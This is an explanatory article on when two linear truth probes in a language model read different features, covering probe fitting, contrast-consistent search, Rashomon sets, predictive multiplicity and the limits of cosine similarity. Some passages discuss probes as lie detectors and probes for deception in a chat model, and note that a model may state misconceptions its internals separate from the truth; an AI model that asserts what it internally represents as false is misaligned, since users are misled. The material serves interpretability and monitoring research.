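# Deciding when two truth probes in a language model count as different features

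## What a truth probe is and why two of them may need comparing

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from a language model's internal state as it processes the statement. Researchers build such probes because a model's written answers are a poor guide to the information inside it. For example, a model may repeat a common misconception even when its internal state separates the right answer from the wrong one. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) measured a 40% gap between the accuracy of their probes and the accuracy of the model's written answers. They tested LLaMA-7B, a small open model from that year, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions.

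Probes are easy to make, and several can be about equally accurate on the same statements and still differ. It is then unclear whether they all detect one feature inside the model or several features that happen to coincide on those statements.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. The list has 1,024 numbers in UnifiedQA and 4,096 in GPT-J, two models common in early probing work, and can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Fitting a probe requires choosing a layer and a token. Most people use the last token because the model has processed the whole statement by then. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, based their choice on an experiment. They swapped activations between a prompt with a true statement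 and a prompt with a false one, and found that swaps at the end of the statement changed the model's true-or-false answer. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset it covered.

Nearly all the probes in this literature are linear. A linear probe computes w·x + b by multiplying each number in the activation x by a weight, adding up the products, and adding a constant b. If the result is above zero, the probe classifies the statement as true. The weight vector w is the probe direction, and b only moves the threshold. Besides accuracy, the usual measure of success is the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe scores every false statement above every true one. The AUROC does not depend on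 the threshold, which helps when a probe is applied to a new kind of text. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), switching from plain sentences to chat-formatted ones shifted the offset of the probe's scores but left its direction usable.

### Fitting a probe with labels

Given statements with known truth values, there are three common ways to find w.

Logistic regression turns w·x + b into a probability and adjusts w and b in steps until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical recipe. It takes the final token's activation at one layer, subtracts the average activation, drops b, and trains on 70% of the statements for 1,000 steps with a penalty on large weights.

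The difference of class means needs no training. It is the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The threshold can be halfway between the two means.

Linear discriminant analysis corrects the same difference, using w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻). Σ is the covariance of the activations around the mean of their own class, so it measures how activations vary for reasons other than truth. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the probe away from directions in which this variation is large.

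These methods can disagree even when there is only one truth feature to find. In an invented example, each activation has two numbers. Truth contributes t, which is +1 or −1, to the first number. An unrelated property, such as whether the sentence is long, contributes g, which is +0.5 or −0.5, to both, so the activation is (t + g, g). Long and short sentences are equally common among the true and the false, so the class means differ only in the first number, and the difference of means gives w = (1, 0). That probe's output is t + g, which always has the right sign because g is too small to flip it. Linear discriminant analysis also accounts for how the two numbers vary together within each class. With a trace of noise so that Σ has an inverse, it gives roughly w = (1, −1), whose output is t because g cancels out. Logistic regression without a penalty also gives the direction (1, −1), since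 that direction leaves the widest gap between the classes. The two directions are 45 degrees apart, yet a probe along either one classifies every statement correctly.

Marks and Tegmark used a picture much like this one to argue for the difference of means, because it finds (1, 0), the direction in which truth actually moves the activation, and logistic regression misses it. On real activations, *How Context Shapes Truth* found logistic regression somewhat more accurate, though the difference of means did reasonably well. Logistic regression also requires choosing how strongly to penalise large weights, and the data don't determine that choice. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) leaves such probes out of its main analysis because the features they rely on depend on it. The same model, dataset and labels can therefore yield several directions.

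### Fitting a probe without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds a truth probe without labels by using the fact that exactly one of "Yes" and "No" is the right answer to a yes-no question. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wrote two versions of questions such as "Are cats mammals?", one with "Yes" appended and one with "No". To remove the effect of the appended word, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the activation of each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No". They then trained a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that add up to one, using the penalty (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)². A second penalty, the square of the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻, keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. They trained the probe ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest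 total penalty. On the models of 2022, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers.

Neither penalty determines which end of the direction means "true". Replacing w and b with −w and −b turns every probability p into 1 − p. If a pair already sums to one, this swaps p⁺ and p⁻ and leaves both penalties unchanged. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) showed that the probe's final answer depends only on whether w·(x⁺ − x⁻) is positive, so the reversed probe gives the opposite answer to every question. A probe that gets every question wrong can therefore score as well on the penalties as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which reintroduces one bit of label information. Principal component analysis, which takes the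 direction of greatest variation, has the same ambiguity, and *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) resolves it by majority vote over labelled examples.

Two candidate probes therefore have to be aligned before they are compared, so that a high score means "true" for both. Otherwise, a probe and a copy with its sign flipped would look like two different candidates that disagree about everything. In easy cases, a few labelled statements are enough to choose the sign. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.1 on them, flipping the sign of w raises it to 0.9. Aligning each probe with the labels is safer than flipping one until it agrees with the other, which could hide a real disagreement.

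### How several candidates arise

A candidate is any probe accurate or self-consistent enough that it might be reading truth. The easiest way to get a second one is to run the same search again from a new random seed. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave Chinchilla-70B prompts in which a character named Alice sorts texts by topic. Alice dislikes capitalism, so she gives a wrong answer when the text is about a company, but otherwise she answers correctly. They fitted CCS probes from 50 seeds, using the same data and penalties each time. On the company texts, almost half of the probes predicted Alice's answer instead of the correct one, while on the other topics the probes did well. It is not clear how common such splits are. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito, Maiya and colleagues tried the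 experiment on three other models and could not reproduce the result.

Training on different data can also produce a different probe. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements of the form "x is larger than y" and tested them on "x is smaller than y". According to the recheck of their results in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the difference-of-means probe was right 7% of the time on Llama-2-13B and 55% of the time on Llama-2-70B. The 55% looks like guessing, but 7% is too far below chance for that. A probe that reads something like "the first number is the bigger one" would get the test statements wrong, because that property always coincides with truth in the training statements and with falsehood in the test statements. A classifier that saw only the wording, with no access to the model, scored 0%. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that probes trained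 on different question-answering tasks were close to perpendicular.

Researchers can also look for a second truth direction by constraining the search so that it can't reuse the first. Li and colleagues turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-answer pairs and trained a separate probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B (an attention head is one of the parallel units within a layer that move information between tokens). The best head's probe reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs. To get a second axis for plotting the activations inside a head, they trained another probe on the same data, with its direction constrained to be orthogonal to the first. The second probe still beat chance, which they took as a sign that truth occupies a subspace of several dimensions rather than a single line.

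That reading may be right, but the result alone is weak evidence for it. Even random directions can beat chance. Fry and colleagues found that untrained random directions averaged 64% accuracy over four models and five datasets, against 71% for CCS. A second direction that predicts the labels might also track truth, or it might track something that correlates with truth in TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues took the constraint from earlier work, which had a stronger result. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) ran a similar constrained search repeatedly and obtained 20 mutually orthogonal CCS probes with only a slight loss of average accuracy, which is possible because the same information can be spread over many directions.

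### One feature or several

Suppose two probes both classify "Paris is in France" as true and "Cats are reptiles" as false, and both are right about a thousand simple statements like these. One probe may detect whether a statement is true, and the other whether most people believe it. Most people believe the true statements in this set and reject the false ones, so accuracy on the set can't distinguish the probes. "The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon" could distinguish them, because it is false but widely believed.

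A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents and that can vary independently of other such properties. If the two probes read the same feature from two directions, those directions are redundant encodings of it, and the probes should agree on the Great Wall too, apart from noise. The (1, 0) and (1, −1) probes of the invented example are redundant, although the first also picks up some sentence length. If the probes read features whose values differ on some inputs, such as "true" and "the first number is the bigger one", the features are distinct, no matter how closely they match on the data at hand.

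A probe that seems to track truth may be tracking something else, and surface wording is one of the easier alternatives to rule out. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a classifier given only the words, trained on statements about cities and their negations, scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, where the published probes had scored 96% and 99%. It is harder to rule out that a probe tracks how likely or coherent a text is, or who believes it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a probe for what people of a past era believed was nearly orthogonal to the truth probe, which suggests that at least some models represent belief separately from truth. The same paper still lists likelihood and coherence as things its truth probe might be tracking.

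Calling two probes "the same" can mean that they point in the same direction, give the same answers, or have the same effect on the model when someone shifts its activations along their directions. Probes can match in one of these senses and differ in another. In the invented example, the probes give the same answers but point in different directions. Conversely, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that different features can have almost identical probe directions unless the lengths of the vectors involved are limited. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes classified about as well as logistic regression, but their directions did more to change the model's output. Which sense matters depends on the use. Someone who wants a lie detector cares about the answers, above all on statements that nobody has checked,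 while someone who wants to make a model more truthful by shifting its activations cares about the effect.

The number of distinct features matters most to people who have few labels they trust, for instance because human experts cannot settle the questions. Burns had hoped that truth-like features would be few enough to list, so that a little extra information would pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubted this, because features that represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people are useful to a model trained to predict internet text. If twenty candidate probes read redundant encodings of one feature, any of them will do, and choosing one requires no labels. If they read twenty distinct features, choosing requires labels on statements where the probes disagree, and those will often be the statements for which trusted labels are hardest to get.

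## What is known about equally good models that differ

The statistician Leo Breiman described the problem of equally accurate models in 2001, before truth probes existed. In a paper on the "two cultures" of statistics, he observed that many different formulas often fit a dataset with about the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Breiman was worried about using such models as explanations. If one accurate model of heart disease relies mostly on age and an equally accurate one relies mostly on blood pressure, the accuracy of either model is no reason to believe its explanation of the disease. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) compares this to causal inference, where many causal models can be compatible with the same observations.

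To make the idea precise, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, fixed a class of models F, a loss L, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose loss exceeds that of the reference model by at most ε:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_ref) + ε}

In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) used the best-fitting model in the class as the reference. For a linear truth probe, the class is all possible weight vectors, and the loss could be the squared error, the logistic loss or the two CCS penalties. The set of equally good models therefore depends on the statements, the loss and the tolerance, all of which the researcher chooses.

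D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. One of their examples is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the length of an infection D. Early in an epidemic, the number of cases grows at the rate β − 1/D, so case counts determine that difference but not β or D separately. As an invented example, β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but in the standard equations the first leads to a peak with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak below 5%. The forecast depends on where the fitting program starts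 its search.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times, usually changing only the random seed. They checked that the copies did equally well on the ordinary test set, then gave them stress tests, which use inputs that reveal properties the ordinary test set doesn't measure. Some stress tests compare accuracy across subgroups of the data. Others alter the whole test set, for instance by blurring every image. A third kind changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output changes.

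In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on photographs from the ImageNet benchmark. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict how its accuracy on pixelated ones would compare with that of other copies. A larger classifier, with 86.2% accuracy on ordinary photographs, showed the same pattern, with the standard deviation rising from 0.1 points on ordinary photographs to 0.8 on pixelated ones.

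The evidence for underspecification is the spread among the copies, not the fall in their average, because a flaw shared by all the copies could also lower the average. Since a spread can be noise, D'Amour and colleagues compared it with the spread they would expect if errors fell at random among the copies. The spread was about what chance would produce on ordinary photographs (p = 0.203), but much larger on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings (p = 0.002).

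The copies' accuracies on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, yet two copies gave different labels to 51% of the images on average, against 25% for ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of this disagreement comes from having many possible labels, because two copies can both be wrong in different ways. Two truth probes can't both be wrong in different ways on a true-or-false question, but they can have equal accuracy and make their mistakes on different statements. Measuring how often they disagree therefore requires comparing their answers one by one.

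The example closest to a truth probe is the polygenic risk score, a linear model from genetics that predicts a trait from a weighted sum of genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so geneticists sort them into groups and keep one representative of each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure, each with a different choice of representatives. The scores had similar errors on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their errors varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

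The random seed can also change what a language model relies on. In one study, researchers pretrained BERT from five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 copies had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between their handling of "he" and "she" and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some copies therefore relied on gender much more than others, and the degree of reliance was almost unrelated to accuracy.

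Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with 50 CCS seeds has much the same design, with the texts about companies as the stress test. It used only one language model, so the underspecification was in the search for a probe.

### Counting the conflicting answers

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of how much equally good classifiers disagree. Both compare a baseline classifier, normally the most accurate one, with every competitor whose error rate is at most ε higher. Ambiguity is the share of inputs that at least one competitor classifies differently from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs whose classification would change if a single competitor replaced the baseline. Ambiguity can be larger than discrepancy, because different competitors can disagree with the baseline on different inputs, but it is never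 smaller.

Their small example shows how much discrepancy and ambiguity can differ. There are 100 points with two yes-or-no properties, 25 points for each combination, and a point is positive if it has exactly one of the properties. A linear classifier can get at most 75 points right, and four classifiers do. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. But on each point, at least one of the other three disagrees with the baseline, so ambiguity is 100%.

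Marx and colleagues mainly report results on predicting whether people will be arrested again. One dataset had records of 5,380 people scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that some American courts use. The best linear classifier misclassified 32.7% of them. Among classifiers with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, one changed the prediction for 17% of people, and 44% of people received a conflicting prediction from at least one. This second share, called ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across eight such datasets at the same tolerance.

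They also proved a limit on discrepancy. When there are only two possible answers and two classifiers disagree, one of them must be wrong, so the share of disagreements can't exceed the sum of their error rates. That sum is at most 2R + ε if the baseline has error rate R and the other classifier's error rate is at most ε higher. For the COMPAS data the limit is 66%, far above the 17% they found. For a truth probe with 3% error and an ε of one percentage point, it is only 7%, so the two probes must agree on at least 93% of the statements, whatever features they read. High accuracy therefore nearly guarantees high agreement on the data used to measure it, which makes that agreement weak evidence that two probes read the same feature.

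The amount of disagreement found also depends on how competing models are searched for. Marx and colleagues found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44% when they searched all linear classifiers with an exact optimisation method, but only 7% and 10% when they fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties. Refitting a truth probe with a few dozen seeds and penalties is likely to miss competitors in the same way. Disagreement among the refits shows that the problem is real, but there may be other equally good probes even if the refits agree.

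The results also depend on what counts as equally good. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extended the two measures to models that output probabilities. Both changed considerably depending on whether the competing models were near-optimal in loss, AUROC or calibration (how well the probabilities match actual frequencies). The dataset with the highest ambiguity was not the one with the highest discrepancy. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argued that worst-case figures can exaggerate the problem. Many distinct models may fit equally well and still give mostly the same predictions, so the number of models matters less than how much their predictions overlap. It also recommends checking where the disagreements fall, such as whether they cluster near the decision threshold. For truth probes, disagreements near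 the threshold could easily be noise, but confident disagreements need another explanation.

### The set of good linear probes

For a linear probe with squared loss, the whole Rashomon set has a simple shape. Let the label y be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let L(w) be the average of (w·x − y)² over the data. The constant b can count as one more weight, on a coordinate that always equals 1. Let w* be the weights with the lowest loss, and let d = w − w* be the difference between some other probe and the best one. The other probe's error on a statement is

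w·x − y = (w*·x − y) + d·x

Squaring this and averaging over the data gives three terms. The average of (w*·x − y)² is L(w*). The cross term, 2(w*·x − y)(d·x), averages to zero. Otherwise a small step along d or −d would lower the loss, and w* would not be the best. What remains is the average of (d·x)², which equals dᵀΣd. Here Σ is the average of xxᵀ, the second-moment matrix of the activations, and not the within-class covariance of linear discriminant analysis. Therefore

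L(w) − L(w*) = (w − w*)ᵀΣ(w − w*)

The Rashomon set, which is every w for which the right-hand side is at most ε, is an ellipsoid centred on w*. A step of length s from w* along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ adds λs² to the loss, so the ellipsoid extends √(ε/λ) in either direction along that eigenvector. Since λ is the average squared size of the activations along the eigenvector, the weights can change a lot in directions where the activations are small, with almost no increase in loss. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) gives the same result for a wider class of additive models and credits the linear case to Semenova and colleagues.

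In an invented example with two coordinates, let Σ = diag(1, 0.0001), w* = (1, 0) and ε = 0.01. The set's half-axes are √(0.01/1) = 0.1 and √(0.01/0.0001) = 10. The probe w = (1, 10) is on the boundary of the set, with an excess loss of 10² × 0.0001 = 0.01, even though it is nearly perpendicular to w*. A probe that outputs zero for every statement has an excess loss of 1.

Real probes often have even more freedom. With 1,000 training statements and activations of 4,096 numbers, at least 3,096 eigenvalues of the training data's Σ are zero. The training loss doesn't constrain the weights along the corresponding eigenvectors, so the penalty on large weights or the starting point determines those components of the weights. Steering vectors, which people add to activations to change a model's output, can have a similar freedom if some of their components don't affect the output.

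The large number of good probes doesn't mean that there are many features. Semenova and colleagues measure a Rashomon set by its volume and derive a formula for it in linear regression. In the example, multiplying the second coordinate by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 leaves every probe's outputs the same but shrinks the ellipse to a circle of radius 0.1, with a hundredth of the area. Volume in weight space therefore changes with the units of the activations, even though the number of features stays the same.

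### Different weights and different answers

The excess loss dᵀΣd is also the average squared difference between the two probes' outputs. Every probe in the ellipsoid therefore gives nearly the same outputs as w* on the data used to compute Σ. In the example, the second coordinate is typically about 0.01 in size, so the outputs of (1, 0) and (1, 10) typically differ by about 0.1.

Whether they also agree on other inputs depends on the second coordinate. If it stays this small on every text, the two probes differ only in their weights. But if a new kind of text produces the activation (1, −0.3), the probe (1, 0) outputs 1, which means "true", and the probe (1, 10) outputs 1 − 3 = −2, which means "false".

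A formula from Laberge and colleagues makes it possible to find such inputs without fitting any competing probes. Over the whole Rashomon set, the output for an activation x ranges over

w*·x ± √(ε xᵀΣ⁻¹x)

For x = (1, 0.01), which resembles the data, the range is 1 ± 0.14, so every good probe answers "true". For x = (1, −0.3), the range is about 1 ± 3, so good probes can give either answer. The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x is large when x is unusual compared with the data, so a few extra labels on unusual statements would distinguish the probes best.

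Only a difference in answers suggests that two probes are distinct features, and the genetic scores show that finding one can depend on which inputs are compared. Swapping one variant for another in its group changed the weights but hardly affected the errors among British participants, though the same swap could affect the errors a great deal in other populations.

Two probes that give different answers may still read the same truth feature. The probe (1, 10), for example, may read the same feature as (1, 0) and also pick up an irrelevant property that happens to be strong in the new texts. Disagreements are stronger evidence of distinct features when they follow a pattern that someone can name. D'Amour and colleagues looked for such a pattern among 20 fine-tuned copies of BERT that scored how similar two sentences are. They used principal component analysis on the copies' deviations from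 their average score. The largest component covered 22% of the variation, and its most extreme examples were sentences about occupations with strong gender stereotypes, such as a man paired with a nurse. This pointed to a specific property that some copies used more than others. Similarly, if two truth probes disagreed mainly about popular misconceptions, that would be better evidence of distinct features than the same number of scattered disagreements.

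### What to do with many good models

One response is to report on the whole set of good models instead of a single member. Marx and colleagues want developers to publish ambiguity and discrepancy alongside test error, so that the people affected can take part in choosing a model. Fisher and colleagues report the lowest and highest reliance on a given variable among the models in the Rashomon set. They measure reliance by scrambling the variable and dividing the new loss by the old one, so a value of 2 means that the loss doubles and a value of 1 means that it doesn't change. Such a range can support a conclusion that a single model can't. The formula behind COMPAS is secret, so they studied models that predict its scores well, and concluded that race, sex and their proxies are probably not the dominant factors in the formula.

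The main practical limit is computation. Fisher and colleagues left the calculation for neural networks as an open problem, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists describing the Rashomon set among ten grand challenges for the field. Linear probes with squared loss are an easy case because their Rashomon set is an ellipsoid. But the ellipsoid describes which probes the data permit, not what the language model represents. In the example, it contains both (1, 10) and (1, −10), whether or not the model represents anything along the second coordinate. A wide range of admissible probes therefore shows that the data don't settle what the model represents.

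Another response is to seek consensus among the models. Breiman suggested averaging them, which often improves ordinary accuracy. D'Amour objects that averaging contradictory causal models rarely gives the right one. He also reports that when copies of a model varied a lot on a stress test, their average could do worse than the best copy. Laberge and colleagues instead keep only the claims on which every good model agrees and abstain from the rest. In their test case, five neural networks learned a formula in which two variables mattered equally. Four networks ranked one variable higher, and the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, ranked the other higher. Abstaining was correct, whereas a majority vote would have wrongly ranked one variable above the other.

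A larger tolerance admits more models and leaves fewer claims that all of them support, so abstention becomes more common. Laberge and colleagues choose the tolerance by plotting this trade-off and looking for a bend in the curve. Abstention may be a serious drawback for truth probes. If one probe tracks truth and another tracks common belief, requiring consensus means answering only where truth and belief coincide and abstaining on popular misconceptions, where an answer would be most useful.

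More data can make equally good models agree more. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) compared how such models ranked the importance of variables in five public datasets. The rankings varied widely with fewer than 128 samples and converged as the number of samples grew. The study did not test neural networks. But more data of the same kind can't separate truth from common belief if the two always coincide in it.

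The remaining response is to constrain the choice during training. Rudin and colleagues describe a general method of minimising the loss plus a penalty on models that are hard to understand. Semenova and colleagues argue that this is more promising when the Rashomon set is large, because a large set is more likely to contain a simple model that is also accurate. For a probe, even a small penalty on large weights settles the invented example. A penalty of 0.001 times the squared length of w adds only 0.001 to the loss for (1, 0) but about 0.1 for (1, 10), so training favours (1, 0). That preference comes from the penalty and is little evidence about which probe reads truth. An extra criterion also does not always leave a single model. When Marx and colleagues also required similar accuracy across ethnic groups in the COMPAS data, they still found 102 competing models.

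Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the constraint to the language model itself. They point out that a probe shows only that information is decodable, not that the model uses it. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, has an extra module just before the output layer that gives each named concept its own direction. The concepts come from a library of over 33,000, which an automatic annotator used to label more than a trillion tokens of training text. The scores for the next token are an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder, so each concept's direction has a known role in the output, and nobody has to search for it afterwards. The loss in performance was small and did not grow with scale. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2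 to 16 times as much computation.

This approach can't be applied to an existing language model, and some of each prediction can still pass through the remainder. It also depends on the concept labels. If nearly all the passages labelled "true" were also widely believed, the built-in direction could track either truth or how widely a claim is believed.

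## Comparing probes by the angle between their directions

The simplest way to compare two probes is to measure the angle between their weight vectors u and v. Researchers usually report the cosine of that angle, called cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors or the constants b, which is reasonable because neither changes how a probe ranks statements.

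Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that u lies along the first axis, the cosine between u and a random direction is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The cosine has mean 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. For Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have d = 8,192 dimensions, that is about 0.011. A cosine of 0.1, which many people would call nearly perpendicular, is therefore about nine standard deviations above the mean for random directions.

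This chance level assumes that every direction is equally likely, which isn't true of fitted probes. The same condition came up in the discussion under *The geometry of feelings and nonsense*, a LessWrong post about perpendicular concept directions. If someone assigns "true" and "false" at random and takes the difference of the class means, the result varies most along the directions where the activations vary most. Suppose that nearly all the variation is spread evenly over 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. The cosine between two such probes would then have a standard deviation of about 1/√100 = 0.1. Shuffling the labels and refitting the probes gives a more realistic chance level than the formula.

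A cosine well below 1 doesn't show that two probes read different features, or even that they give different answers. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, fitted five probes for each of three behaviours of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including deception. Two of the five used the difference of means and three used logistic regression, and they also differed in how they combined the tokens of a text. Bajwa and Poesio aligned the signs and computed the cosine for every pair. They took a cosine near 1 to mean that two methods found the same direction, and values well below 1 to mean "genuinely different directions". That is correct as geometry, but three of the five deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on, so each of them separated honest from deceptive examples perfectly, whatever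 the angles between them.

### The angle can mislead in both directions

Two invented examples show how poorly the angle can reflect the similarity of the probes' behaviour. In each, the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero, so their covariance matrix Σ is diagonal, with the two variances as its diagonal entries.

First, let Σ = diag(1, 0.0001) and compare the probes (1, 0) and (1, 10), both of which are in the ellipsoid of good probes described earlier. Their cosine is 1/√101 = 0.10, an angle of 84 degrees. But their outputs, x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂, have variances of 1 and 1.01 and a covariance of 1, so their correlation is 1/√1.01 = 0.995. Someone who judged by the angle would count these probes as two candidates, when they are practically one.

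Now let Σ = diag(0.01, 1). The probes (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3) have a fairly high cosine of 0.91/1.09 = 0.83, but their outputs mostly disagree on these data. Because x₁ is typically 0.1 in size and 0.3x₂ is typically 0.3, the term on which the probes have opposite signs dominates both outputs. The outputs each have a variance of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 and their covariance is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, so their correlation is −0.8.

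Even perpendicular probes can have related outputs. The outputs of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the two coordinates, which can be correlated to any degree if Σ has nonzero off-diagonal entries. Teneggi and Sulam (2024) make the same point about image classifiers in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*. A classifier's weights can be perpendicular to the direction for "stripes" even though its output depends statistically on how stripy the image is.

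### Why the angle has no fixed meaning

The angle between two probes' directions depends on the units of the activations, even though the probes' outputs don't. Suppose we replace every activation x with Ax, where A is any invertible matrix, and every weight vector w with A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. Each probe's output is then wᵀA⁻¹Ax = w·x, as before. In the first example, A = diag(1, 100) changes the weights to (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which raises their cosine from 0.10 to 0.995.

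This happens in practice because many people standardise activations before fitting a probe, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Bajwa and Poesio did this for logistic regression but took the difference of means on unstandardised activations. A fair comparison of the two requires converting the logistic weights back to the original coordinates. For example, if the coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 10, the weights (1, 1) on standardised activations define the same probe as (1, 0.1) on the original ones. Without the conversion, the cosine between these two weight vectors is only 0.77, even though they define the same probe.

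Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, argues that a language model doesn't fix the right coordinates for measuring angles, even though its later layers use the activations as they are. The weights that follow a hidden layer can undo an invertible linear map of it, which gives a network with different internal angles and the same outputs. This argument needs a qualification for current language models such as Llama, which divide each activation by its root-mean-square size before every block of computation. A rotation leaves that size unchanged, but a general invertible map does not, so the later weights can't always undo the map exactly. The ordinary angle may therefore mean somewhat more in these models than Cain's argument allows, but it still doesn't measure how closely two probes agree.

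A language model represents the text so far as a vector λ and each possible next token as a vector γ, called its unembedding. At the last step, it gives each token a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A, preserves every probability. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it is the same for both versions. But the replacement can change the angles between concept directions, so there is no obvious reason for ordinary angles to be meaningful.

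They therefore propose choosing the geometry by a principle. Two concepts are "causally separable" if each can vary freely without the other, as with English or French and male or female ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"). A causal inner product is any inner product under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. To find one, Park and colleagues assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept reveals little about a separable one. This leads to a formula that uses the covariance of the unembeddings:

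⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

In a test on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, the formula made most pairs of concept directions nearly perpendicular. The exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as different kinds of verb form. The formula used no information about which concepts were separable, so this result is some evidence that the geometry is sensible.

The causal inner product is hard to use for truth probes. Its derivation leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they had no principle for choosing them. They also leave intermediate layers, where truth probes usually work best, to future research. And their definition requires that the value of a concept can be read off the output word. This works for gender, since "queen" is female in any text, but no single next word marks a statement as true in every text.

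Plain cosines between unembeddings determine little about a model's probabilities. *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML) proves that for any two unembeddings, there is another model with the same probabilities for every input in which their cosine is 1 or −1. For example, adding the same vector to every unembedding changes all the scores λ·γ by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The unembeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular. Adding (1, −2) to both gives (2, −2) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 1. Adding (−0.5, −0.5) instead gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), with a cosine of −1.

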